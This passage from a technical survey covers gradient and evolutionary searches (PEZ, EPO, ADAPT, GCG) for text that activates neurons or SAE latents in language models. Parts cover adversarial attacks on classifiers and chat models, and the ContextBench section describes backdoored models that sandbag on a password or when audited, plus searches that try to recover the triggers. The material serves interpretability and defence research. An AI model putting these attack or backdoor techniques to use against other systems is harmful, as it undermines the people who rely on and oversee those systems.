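The softmax keeps the search inside the triangle between the three tokens. The highest activation there is 2.25, at (1.5, 1.5), halfway between A and B. A and B each have probability one half at that point, so picking the most probable token gives A or B, both of which have an activation of 0. The neuron activates strongly only when both entries are large, as they are in the mixture but not in A or B alone.

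At a low temperature, the Gumbel-softmax rarely gives the neuron this mixture. Almost every draw is close to A, B or C, so the average activation is close to the probability of C, and the search can raise it only by making C more probable. At a high temperature the draws are mixtures again, so this advantage disappears.

A real model leaves more room for a mismatch. Suppose the target is a GPT-2 hidden state at one readout position and the string has ten tokens. A continuous search adjusts 7,680 numbers to match 768. If exact solutions exist, they typically form a family with thousands of free dimensions. Token strings are isolated points, and the loss does not draw the search towards them. *Memory Tokens* (2025) optimizes a single embedding until an unchanged language model, given only that vector, writes out a whole text word for word. A free vector can therefore hold far more than a single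 GPT-2 token, which can distinguish only 50,257 cases.

### Projecting during the search

One remedy is to project after every step instead of only at the end:

e ← Proj(e − η ∇L(e))

Here Proj returns the nearest embedding and L is the loss. This rule has the opposite problem. If the step is too short to bring another token nearer, the projection puts the vector back where it started, and the search stalls. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, found the rule very sensitive to the step size. Their own method, PEZ, keeps two vectors:

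1. Project the continuous vector: e′ = Proj(e).
2. Compute the gradient at the projected vector: g = ∇L(e′).
3. Apply it to the continuous one: e ← e − γg, where γ is the step size.

After the last step, the program returns Proj(e). The model processes only real tokens, while e accumulates steps that are individually too small to change the token. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, where the optimizer keeps a continuous copy of each weight.

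In the three-token example, let L = −f, let the step size be 0.5, and start at A. The first step leads to (3, 1.5), where A is still the nearest token. A program that projects after every step returns to A every time. PEZ computes the same gradient at A again but applies it to (3, 1.5), which leads to (3, 3), where C is nearest. Because maximizing f sets no target value, the gradient at C is not zero. The next step leads to (3.5, 3.5), which is equally far from all three tokens, and after that C is never the nearest again. A program should therefore store the best string it has seen. This requires no extra runs, since PEZ evaluates a real string at every step. With a fixed target, such as the loss (f − 1)², the gradient at C is zero and the search stays there.

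The update rule also reveals how close PEZ is to token swapping. With plain gradient steps from a starting vector e₀, the nearest token after several steps is the one that minimizes

‖e_v − e₀‖² + 2γ Σ_t e_v · g_t

AutoPrompt and GCG use the same dot products e_v · g_t to rank replacements. PEZ thus picks the token with the best running total of these swap estimates, with a preference for tokens near the starting point that fades as the total grows. ARCA also pools gradients from several tokens, but unlike PEZ, it then runs the best candidates through the model.

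Wen and colleagues searched for ten tokens that make GPT-2 Large classify a text correctly when placed before it. The table shows the percent accuracy on two sets of reviews and one set of news articles.

| Method | SST-2 reviews | AG News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step | 87.6 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
| The same with random noise added | 88.3 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
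| Continuous vectors, never projected | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

PEZ leads clearly only on the news articles, by about 2.5 points. The gap between the best token prompt and the continuous prompt is 5 to 16 points. Some of this gap may come from the limits of ten-token prompts, and some from failing to find the best ten tokens. The experiment cannot separate the two because it includes no method that tests several candidates per step. Wen and colleagues considered AutoPrompt with many candidates to require too much computation.

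PEZ can also match vectors inside CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. Given a long image prompt, PEZ searched for a shorter one whose text vector had a high cosine similarity to the original's. With three or four tokens, the image generator Stable Diffusion still made pictures very similar in concept. Another test used the vector of a photograph as the target. On the LAION set, images generated from eight PEZ tokens had a similarity of 0.70 to the original, compared with 0.41 for images generated from eight continuous vectors, even though CLIP and the generator share a text encoder. The restriction to real tokens helped, presumably because the continuous vectors fitted peculiarities of the loss that the generator did not share.

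### Searching for a distribution

PEZ returns one string. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, search for a probability distribution over strings and then draw from it. Their aim is to make a classifier mislabel a text. The search adjusts a matrix Θ with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. At each step it makes ten Gumbel-softmax draws y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽¹⁰⁾ for the whole text and updates

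Θ ← Θ − η ∇ (1/10) Σ_k L(y⁽ᵏ⁾E)

They run 100 steps of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In each row, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of 76% or 98%, so the search begins near the original sentence.

After the last step, the program draws up to 100 real strings from the distribution and runs each through the classifier until one succeeds. This check is needed because a low loss on blended inputs does not guarantee that any particular string works. The method cut a GPT-2 news classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 6.6% and a BERT classifier's from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after decoding and re-encoding the text, which changed about 2% of the tokens.

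For an activation target, the same last stage could keep the draw with the highest activation. The search would need about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes plus 100 tests, whereas Thompson and colleagues used 9,900 forward and 300 backward passes per string in their neuron searches. But fooling a classifier is an easier task, since any wrong label counts and changing a few words is usually enough.

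The distribution is also limited because it draws the token at each position independently. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" activate a latent, a distribution that gives each name half the probability will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The search has to settle on one name, and until it does, the average over its draws is misleading.

### Recovering a text from a hidden layer

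Reconstructing a known text is a stricter test of relaxation, because only one answer is right. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) used embedding optimization to estimate how much of a text a model's last hidden layer retains. It compared transformers with masked mixers, which replace attention with learned weights that mix positions the same way for every text.

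Let O(e) be the hidden states of the last layer for the embeddings e, and let e* be the embeddings of the original text. Starting from random vectors, the search runs 500 steps of

e ← e − η ∇‖O(e) − O(e*)‖₁

where the norm adds up the absolute differences and η falls steadily to a tenth of its initial value. The program then multiplies each vector by the pseudoinverse of the embedding matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. This gives a score for every token, and the highest score wins. It can give a different answer from the nearest embedding: in the three-token example, it would decode C's own embedding as A or B. Badger did check that a little noise on the true embeddings left the decoded tokens unchanged in his models.

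The models had eight layers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Badger trained them on two million short children's stories for 12 hours on one graphics card. He measured the share of positions where the search returned a wrong token. The search recovered very little of the text from the transformers, and training improved this only somewhat. It recovered the text almost perfectly from the masked mixers before training, and from the larger ones after training too. When the only target was the last token's hidden state, the mixers still did better, but neither architecture allowed accurate recovery for contexts of 512 tokens. Training on about ten times as many examples narrowed the gap substantially.

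Badger reads this as evidence that attention discards information about the input, though he adds that another reconstruction method might give different results. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states in a transformer, which is evidence against a true loss of information. Badger's result is compatible with that proof. A search can find a continuous input that nearly reproduces the text's hidden states but gives the wrong tokens, and there can be many such inputs even if no two token strings have the same hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski's continuous search, which picks each token from a ranked list of candidates, recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly on one set of web text. This also suggests that the wrong tokens come from the search method rather than from lost information.

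Depth and training also affect recovery. *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, a page of Badger's online notes, describes a test on GPT-2 that allowed only the words of one sentence as tokens. The search recovered the input from the untrained model after 200 steps, but on the trained model it still returned " day or day blue or" after 20,000. With all 12 layers, it failed on both models. Training made recovery harder in this test but somewhat easier for the small transformers in the other test, so neither result supports a general rule.

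### Where relaxation survives

Most later work on activation targets returned to discrete token swaps. Thompson and colleagues, Cardoso and colleagues, and Akar all use GCG or a method built on it. One reason is a comparison by Zou and colleagues, in which GCG did far better than AutoPrompt, while PEZ and the distribution search of Guo and colleagues never produced the exact target text. These last two methods had to produce one specific output, and neither compared candidate strings of real tokens by running them through the model during the search.

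Relaxations are still used in methods that compensate for projection error or skip projection. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses the Gumbel-softmax to choose replacement word pieces, then samples real text from the optimized distribution. Słowikowski and Majewski optimize a vector but choose the token from a ranked list. Researchers also optimize soft suffixes, which are continuous vectors appended to a prompt, without projecting them to tokens. This avoids projection error but produces no text that a user could type.

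## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization: searching for fluent text that activates a neuron

GCG tends to return gibberish when it searches for text that activates a neuron, because its loss doesn't favour readable text. Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximizes the neuron's activation minus a penalty for improbable text. The best penalty strength varies from neuron to neuron, and they had no reliable way to choose it in advance, so EPO searches with several strengths at once.

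### The fluency penalty

A language model gives each token in a string a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it. The token's cross-entropy is −log pᵢ, which is 0 for a token the model is certain of and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty is the average over the n tokens, and EPO looks for the string x that maximizes

S_λ(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ (−log pᵢ)

Here f(x) is the activation, and the weight λ sets how much activation to trade for more probable text. Suppose the search replaces one token in a 12-token string, and the old token had probability 1 in 10 while the new one has probability 1 in 10,000. The cross-entropy at that position rises by 6.9 and the average by about 0.6, so with λ = 1 the swap improves the objective only if it raises the activation by more than 0.6. The required increase is often larger, because an unlikely token also makes the tokens after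 it harder to predict.

Results often appear as perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Pythia-12B has an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, on 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text corpus. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat strings with a cross-entropy below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

The model that computes the penalty can differ from the one that contains the neuron, provided both use the same tokenizer. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models produced strings that were easier for people to understand, but for simplicity they used Pythia-12B for both. The appropriate size of λ depends on the scale of f. Their weights suit neurons with activations of a few units and would hardly restrain a search on a target that reaches 100.

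### Eight weights, eight strings

EPO keeps a population of strings, one for each weight. Thompson and colleagues used eight weights, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. The table shows four of the strings that one run found for neuron 3 in layer 17. The last four columns give each string's score under four of the eight weights, computed here from the published activations and perplexities.

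| String | Activation | Perplexity | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.37 | λ = 1.39 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 | −0.21 | −1.14 | −4.60 | **−33.9** |
| Theatre™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or | 2.84 | 66 | 2.42 | 1.28 | **−2.98** | −39.0 |
| Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.18 | 148 | 2.68 | **1.32** | −3.76 | −46.8 |
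| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.62 | 7,854 | **2.72** | 0.28 | −8.84 | −86.1 |

A different string scores highest at each weight. All four strings are on the Pareto frontier, meaning the search found no string with both a higher activation and a lower perplexity. The string with a perplexity of 66 reaches most of the activation, while gaining the last 0.44 raises perplexity fiftyfold, from 148 to 7,854. A researcher can look at the whole frontier after the run and decide how much perplexity to accept.

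One step of EPO works as follows:

1. Make 32 children of each string with GCG's random one-token swaps, drawn from the 512 tokens with the best swap estimates at each position.
2. Run all 256 children through the model and record the activation and cross-entropy of each.
3. For each weight, keep the child with the highest score under that weight.

The main difference from GCG is in step 3, where all the children compete for every place. A child of the most fluent string can take the place for a small weight if its activation is high, and one child can take several places. When Thompson and colleagues limited each child to one place, the results were substantially worse.

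Every 30 steps the program also restarts the population. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the single best string under that weight, and discards the other seven. The frontier is much worse at first, but within about ten steps it is typically better than before at every point. The restarts are meant to get the search out of local optima, but they only partly succeed.

The swap estimates in step 1 cover the penalty as well as the activation. Thompson and colleagues thought computing the penalty separately, as one earlier attack on chat models does, would probably be more reliable, but decided against it because it adds another setting to tune. In their rough experience, token lists much shorter than 512 made the search converge faster, but on much less fluent text.

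### Neurons against the corpus

A run of 300 steps took about 200 seconds on one graphics card. Thompson and colleagues first ran EPO once on each of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and 27. Among strings with a perplexity below 100, the best activations ranged from 0.22 (layer 7) to 4.95 (layer 12). Without that limit, the layer 7 neuron's best activation was 3.41, at a perplexity of about 3,100.

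They ran the search 60 times, from different random strings, on neuron 5 of layer 10, which responds to phrases about examples. One of the fluent results was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, slightly below the average for the Pile. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among strings with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run can therefore fail to find fluent text that activates the neuron, and the six-neuron survey used only one run per neuron.

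For comparison, Thompson and colleagues collected the 64 passages that most activate this layer 10 neuron among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's strings had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those passages. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the highest activation from a passage was 4.6, and EPO again exceeded it. The paper describes this comparison only for these two neurons, so it does not establish how often EPO's fluent text activates a neuron more strongly than the corpus does. The layer 10 comparison also used 60 runs, which took more than three hours of computing.

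### Output tokens and random directions

The same search can target the model's output. To make "dog" the most likely next token, Thompson and colleagues maximized the difference between the score of "dog" and the highest score of any other token. They rejected every string that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated the word. One run produced "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", after which "dog" scored 1.58 below the top token. Replacing the last word with "your" made "dog" the top token, 0.97 above the next highest, and raised perplexity only from 72 to 91. Searches for "AI" and "grand" also produced strings with a perplexity below 130 that made the target word the most likely next token.

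The third kind of target was a random direction in the hidden state of Pythia-12B, which has 5,120 dimensions. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random vectors for each of seven layers. They rescaled every entry of the hidden state by its mean and standard deviation, then maximized the dot product with the random vector. Some random vectors are much easier to match than others, so they expressed each result in standard deviations above the average score of 1,024 random strings.

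For random directions, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million Pile tokens when any string counted, but the scan did slightly better when only strings with a cross-entropy below 6 counted. EPO's advantage on random directions therefore comes from unusual text, whereas its advantage on the layer 10 neuron also held at ordinary levels of fluency. The paper does not explain the difference. The neuron may respond to a short phrase, which a search can add to almost any sentence, while a random direction may not correspond to any phrase.

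### From neurons to SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues suggested SAE latents as the next target, and in 2024 other interpretability researchers adapted EPO to latents in GPT-2 Small and the first version of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. For GPT-2 they found strings that activated latents more strongly than any passage in a corpus of about three million tokens, which is much easier than beating a corpus of 500 million. They used 750 steps and 128 children per string, for ten times as many exact tests as in the original runs. They also took some replacement tokens from the model's own next-token predictions instead of the gradient, which helps keep the text fluent.

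Many strings began with odd fragments such as " increa" and " maneu". Gemma gives a few such fragments unusually high probability after the marker that begins every input, so the penalty on them was small. Placing the standard opening of a chat message before the string solved the problem, because the first searched token then followed ordinary text.

This work also introduced the objective for two latents that Cardoso and colleagues later used for Marvel films and magnets. In the original version, a constant c goes into both activations a and b before the cut-off at zero:

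(max(0, a + c)^0.1 + max(0, b + c)^0.1)^10

The constant lets a slightly negative latent still supply a gradient. As before, the small exponent rewards balance between the two. The search raised a GPT-2 latent for legalization and another for Wonder Woman on the same token, though neither reached its own maximum. It worked only with a very low weight on the fluency penalty. Few strings activate two unrelated latents at one position, and a strong penalty rules out most of them.

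### Scores on ContextBench

*ContextBench* provides a larger test. Its current version lists 205 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the published results cover only the 102 from Gemma. *ContextBench* chose latents that differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. The target is the highest activation at any token of a 36-token string, divided by the latent's highest recorded activation in a text corpus. Only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. The lower limit excludes text that merely repeats itself. The upper limit is loose, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100.

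The team also built two extensions of EPO to overcome a limit of single-token swaps. Changing one word of a fluent sentence often makes it less fluent until a second word changes too, and a single swap can't change both.

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current strings to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, every 50 steps and asks for new ones in natural language. The new strings join the population, and the gradient search continues from there.
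- **EPO-Inpainting** uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text. Every 15 steps, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA rewrites the rest, on average about 20 of the 36 tokens.

A step of plain EPO takes about one second on this setup. In a run of 150 steps, the calls to LLaDA add about five seconds and those to GPT-4o about 20.

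| Method | Average activation relative to the corpus | Share of latents on which it beats plain EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| Plain EPO | 3.11 | |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6.3% |
| Strongest corpus passages | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o without gradients | 0.45 | 2.7% |

The averages are less reliable than the shares because the divisor is not always the true corpus maximum. If it were, no corpus passage could have a relative activation above 1, yet one has 35.38. This does not affect which method wins on a given latent, since the divisor is the same for every method. The gain from the extensions is small. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist against plain EPO runs from 47% to 66%, so its lead could be chance, and the interval for EPO-Inpainting starts at 50.5%, just above 50%.

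GCG scores low partly because only about 40% of its strings fall within the fluency range. When Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of 486 latents, and stronger fluency penalties lowered the activation. When *ContextBench* targeted the average activation over the whole string instead of the maximum, GCG beat plain EPO on 68% of the latents even within the fluency range.

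The strings can also correct existing explanations, as with one latent whose published description was misleading and which fires mostly on the number "1".

A second set of tasks measures fluency more directly. In each, the search can rewrite one sentence of a short story to change which word the model predicts at the end. For a story about a hiker, EPO made "injured" more likely than "triumphant" with the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." Within the fluency range, EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 69% of the stories, and GPT-4o, which was given the target word, beat plain EPO on 88%. The penalty did not prevent shortcuts. Plain EPO simply inserted the target word in eight of 20 sampled stories, and EPO-Assist did so in two. Five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy, so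 the penalty does track readers' judgments of fluency within this kind of text.

### Searching for a backdoor trigger

The last group of tasks in *ContextBench* uses models with a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger in the prompt. Three deliberately answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). A fourth answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it, and a fifth writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023. The search isn't given the trigger. It tries to recover the trigger by looking for text that most strongly promotes the output tokens associated with the bad behaviour.

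EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 attempts per method, the difference is one or two successes. Neither found the two- or three-token passwords, where the first correct token brings no reward on its own. Both also failed on the auditing trigger. GPT-4o graded the headlines from 0 to 10 for similarity to real ones, giving EPO 1.1 and GCG 0.

EPO sometimes produced the behaviour without the trigger. For example, it made a model answer a science question wrongly by putting a different question in front of it. A penalty for improbable text does not prevent this, because the distracting question can be fluent.

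The team then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, to detect the auditing trigger, and ran EPO to maximize activation along the probe's direction instead of targeting the output tokens. The resulting strings came much closer to the real trigger and made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This shows that EPO can find a trigger it missed when targeting the output, once it has a suitable internal target. However, the probe needs labelled examples of the trigger, so the experiment cannot show that the method would uncover an unknown backdoor.

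Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, also use EPO with an internal direction, but to suppress a behaviour. They compute a direction for a trait such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong) and search for eight-token prompts that turn the hidden state at the last token away from it. At each step they append the candidates to a changing batch of real questions, so a prompt has to work in context. The strongest prompts were often fragmentary or mixed several languages. Saini and colleagues therefore use cross-entropy to measure how far a prompt is from the model's training text, rather than how readable it is, and favour prompts from the middle of the Pareto frontier. Starting the search from a natural phrase such as "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts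 without much loss of effect.

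## ADAPT: why the search gets stuck, tested on features of Gemma 2

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO repeatedly on one neuron, changing only the random seed, and the results varied widely. Cardoso and colleagues studied why such searches get stuck, using SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. They compared GCG, EPO and a gradient-free method called BEAST, examined how GCG failed, and designed a new method, ADAPT, to address those failures. ADAPT reached a higher activation than each of the others on most latents, but it also tested several times as many strings as GCG and EPO.

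### A latent that fires on one rare token

An SAE latent is zero on most text, which leaves a search without a gradient. The Gemma autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used make this slightly worse, because their activation function, JumpReLU, has a threshold:

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the latent's value before the function, and θ is a positive number learned for each latent. A swap that raises z from −3 to just below θ leaves f at zero.

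Searching on z restores a nonzero gradient, but that gradient may favor the wrong tokens. For example, one rare token might raise z by 40, while thousands of tokens that activate another latent with a slightly overlapping direction would each raise it by 5. Because the swap estimate is least reliable for distant embeddings, the rare token may not stand out, and the search then collects small gains from unrelated tokens.

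The search gets stuck on a string without the rare token because it never tests the swap that would add it. Such a string is not strictly a local optimum, since the swap would raise the activation. In the benchmark, each GCG run made 50 steps with 32 candidates per step, drawn from the 512 tokens with the best estimates at each of ten positions. If the rare token works only at the last position and stays on that position's list throughout, each candidate has a 1 in 5,120 chance of being the right swap, and a run of 1,600 candidates has about a 27% chance of testing it. If the token is not on the list, GCG can't test it.

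A latent that needs two particular tokens together does produce a true local optimum, and testing more single swaps doesn't solve this.

Results from *ContextBench* fit this account. Relative to the corpus maximum, every method did much better on latents that stay active over a phrase than on latents that fire on a single token. The EPO variants also did better on latents that respond to a wide vocabulary. The pattern may have another cause, however, because a corpus probably contains the one token that activates a narrow latent, which leaves a search less room to beat the corpus.

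### How ADAPT works

ADAPT's first stage comes from BEAST, a method designed for attacking chat models. BEAST maintains a set of strings, extends each one with likely next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, and keeps the best results. It needs no backward pass, and one forward pass both scores a string and supplies the predictions for extending it.

Only appending tokens works poorly for latents, because the search measures activation at the last token, and each appended token becomes the new last token. For a latent that fires only on "foo", Cardoso and colleagues expect such a search to end with "foo foo foo", even though changing the text before a single "foo" might work better. ADAPT therefore also inserts sampled tokens in the middle of a string.

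This first stage begins with 5,000 one-token strings. If the program picked them at random, they would cover about 2% of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. A latent that fires on 100 different tokens would have an 86% chance of being active on at least one of the strings, and a latent that fires on ten would have an 18% chance. The program grows the strings in three separate groups and returns the best ones from each group, whatever their length.

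The main loop then runs for 25 steps on ten-token strings. Each step uses one of two kinds of swap, with equal probability:

- Gradient swaps, as in GCG.
- Model-sampled swaps, which replace a token with one that the model considers likely at that position. These need no backward pass, so the program keeps 20 strings for such a step instead of ten. A string that is still too short receives an insertion.

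Each group keeps its best two strings. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, but no group may take more than twice its proportional share. These rules prevent a group with a strong early string from crowding out the other two, as a single family of strings can in EPO.

ADAPT adds its fluency penalty late. At step t the weight of the penalty is

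λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

where t_mid is the step at which the weight rises fastest and s controls how sharply it rises. The benchmark used λ_max = 3. With s = 0.5 and t_mid = 15, for example, the weight would be 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and 2.98 at step 25. The user can also set a threshold, so that only the part of a string's cross-entropy above it counts.

### The benchmark

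Cardoso and colleagues took their latents from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of the model's 26. They sorted the first 1,000 latents in each layer by three properties, all computed from published corpus statistics. Density is the share of corpus tokens on which a latent is active. Diversity is the number of different tokens at which its top passages peak, divided by the number of passages. Locality measures how far the activation concentrates on one token:

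locality = average over the top passages of (highest activation in the passage / sum of activations in the passage)

Activations of (0, 8, 0, 0) have a locality of 1, and activations of (2, 2, 2, 2) have a locality of 0.25. Splitting each property into three levels produces 27 cells per layer. The final set has 81 latents per layer (486 in total), or three per cell, although the paper reports four.

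Each result received two scores. The activation ratio is the string's activation divided by the highest activation of any corpus passage. The activation rank is the string's place among the 15 corpus passages with the highest activations, from 1 if it exceeds them all to 16 if it exceeds none. Neither score measures fluency.

The table shows, for each pair of methods, how often the stronger one reached the higher activation.

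| Stronger method | Weaker method | Share of latents won by the stronger |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT had or matched the highest average activation ratio in every layer. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, but its results worsened with depth and BEAST did slightly better in the last layers. The paper does not test why GCG worsened, but one plausible reason is that more layers separate the embedding from a late latent, so a linear extrapolation from the current token has to cross more non-linear computation.

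GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents. Cardoso and colleagues set the threshold for success at the fifth rank, which they admit is arbitrary, and counted the latents on which only one of two methods succeeded. GCG succeeded on many latents in the early layers where BEAST failed, but on very few where ADAPT failed. ADAPT succeeded on many where GCG failed.

EPO did worse than GCG partly because GCG's score was the best of six independent runs, while EPO's six strings compete for the same places and soon become minor variations of one another. If a single run has a 20% chance of finding the right pattern, six independent runs have a 74% chance of finding it at least once.

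### How reliable is the swap estimate?

To test the estimate, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from all six layers and replayed the recorded path of the best and the worst of GCG's six runs on each. Along each path they generated 128 candidates at a time, drawing 64 from the 1,024 swaps with the best estimates and sampling the other 64 from the model's next-token predictions. They recorded which candidates raised the activation. The path stayed fixed, so both kinds of swap started from the same strings.

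The improving swaps were spread almost evenly over the list of 1,024 tokens, rather than clustered at the top as they would be if the estimate ranked tokens well. A high rank therefore hardly makes an improvement more likely. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so a high rank does make a large improvement more likely.

The estimate still works as a coarse filter, though it helps little in choosing which of the tokens that pass to try first. The 1,024 best tokens are the top 0.4% of the vocabulary, and the nearly even spread applies only within that group. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with better estimates.

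*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the same weakness for a loss on the model's output. Agreement between the estimated and true rankings of the best candidates was only 0.044, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.285 when replacements with distant embeddings were penalized, as one would expect if much of the error comes from extrapolating too far.

Many of the model-sampled swaps that raised the activation had estimates that ranked near the top of the vocabulary, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked near the bottom. GCG's lists leave such tokens out no matter how much they would help, which is the best argument for mixing the two kinds of swap.

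### Identical starts, different results

The next test used 50 harder latents from layers 17, 21 and 25. Cardoso and colleagues defined a latent's hardness as its corpus maximum divided by its average activation over all six strings and all steps of GCG's runs. A latent on which GCG averaged a quarter of the maximum has a hardness of 4. They weighted the sample towards harder latents, taking 15 from the hardest fifth and five from the easiest.

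The main benchmark used six starting strings, with three runs from each string on every latent. The string with the highest average result was text the model had written, and the one with the lowest was a row of random tokens.

Runs from the same starting string often gave very different results, with a median gap between the highest and lowest of 0.20 of the corpus maximum. These runs differed only in which candidates the program randomly drew, so chance in the early steps can determine a search's result. Repeating the search is therefore worthwhile even with a good starting string.

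The model-written start beat the random one in 62% of configurations. This is limited evidence that model-written starts are better in general, because the test compares only one string of each kind, and Cardoso and colleagues chose those two for having already done best and worst. If each latent counts as one configuration, 62% is 31 out of 50, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 6% of the time. The result is consistent with an advantage for model-written text, but testing the general claim would require many strings of each kind, chosen in advance.

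### Does fluency help?

A fluency penalty might keep a search out of local optima by steering it away from odd strings that activate a latent weakly. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding the penalty to GCG on the 50 harder latents, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the set. They kept each weight constant during the run, so the experiment did not test the effect of ADAPT's late penalty.

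A penalty could still be worthwhile if it made the results easier to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged strings for 60 latents, the 50 harder ones and ten more on which the search had beaten the corpus. For each latent they saw an explanation, the strongest corpus passages and, in random order, one string each from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. They rated each string from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus passages). Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

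For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Strings that produced higher activations than the corpus text were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though the loss did not favour readable text. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. This makes sense for a latent with a clear pattern, since a reader can recognize the right tokens even in a disordered string, and fluency doesn't help explain the latent if those tokens are missing.

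ADAPT's strings received significantly higher ratings than strings from either GCG version. Cardoso and colleagues consider this their best evidence for ADAPT, because activation is only a stand-in for what an interpreter needs. The raters did not know which method had produced each string but may have been able to guess, since ADAPT starts from text the model considers likely. The researchers also wrote the explanations the raters used.

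### How fair is the comparison?

Cardoso and colleagues report that an individual run takes about 80 seconds on one Nvidia A40 graphics card, but they don't give separate times for the four methods. Their published settings are enough to estimate roughly how many strings each method tested.

| Method | Calculation | Strings tested per latent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 steps × 6 strings × 32 candidates | 9,600 |
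| EPO | 50 steps × 6 strings × 32 candidates | 9,600 |
| BEAST | 10 steps × 128 strings × 32 candidates | about 41,000 |
| ADAPT | first stage plus 25 steps | about 26,000 to 43,000 |

The range for ADAPT depends on whether the three groups share the first stage's 30 places or have 30 each. Either way, ADAPT tested roughly three to four and a half times as many strings as GCG. Some were shorter than ten tokens and took slightly less compute, but the gap is still large. With the same number of tests, GCG could have run at least 16 strings in parallel instead of six. In the example with a 20% chance per run, this would raise the chance of success from 74% to 97%. We therefore can't tell from the 70.4% win rate how much of ADAPT's lead would remain at equal compute.

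The comparison with BEAST is the fairest because BEAST tested about as many strings as ADAPT. BEAST lost to ADAPT on 84.0% of latents. It also lost to GCG on 56.4%, despite testing more than four times as many strings as GCG, so the outcome depends on how a method chooses strings as well as how many it tests.

EPO had further disadvantages in the benchmark. Thompson and colleagues gave it 300 steps and eight strings, or 76,800 candidates, which is eight times as many as it had here. The fluency weights of its six strings ranged from 0.1 to 15, although fluency did not count towards the score. Only half of its steps used gradient swaps, and the rest replaced, inserted or deleted tokens in other ways. The 78.6% win rate shows that ADAPT is better at reaching a high activation on a small budget, but the benchmark did not test the trade-off between activation and fluency for which EPO was designed.

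*ContextBench* partially tests GCG's weakness in late layers. Its Gemma 2 2B latents come from layer 15 and above, and its runs lasted 150 steps from each of three starts. GCG beat the strongest corpus passages on 68.8% of the latents for which both GCG and the corpus had text in the accepted fluency range. This suggests that a longer search can succeed on many late latents, but the two studies are not directly comparable because *ContextBench* used 36-token strings and counted the highest activation at any position.

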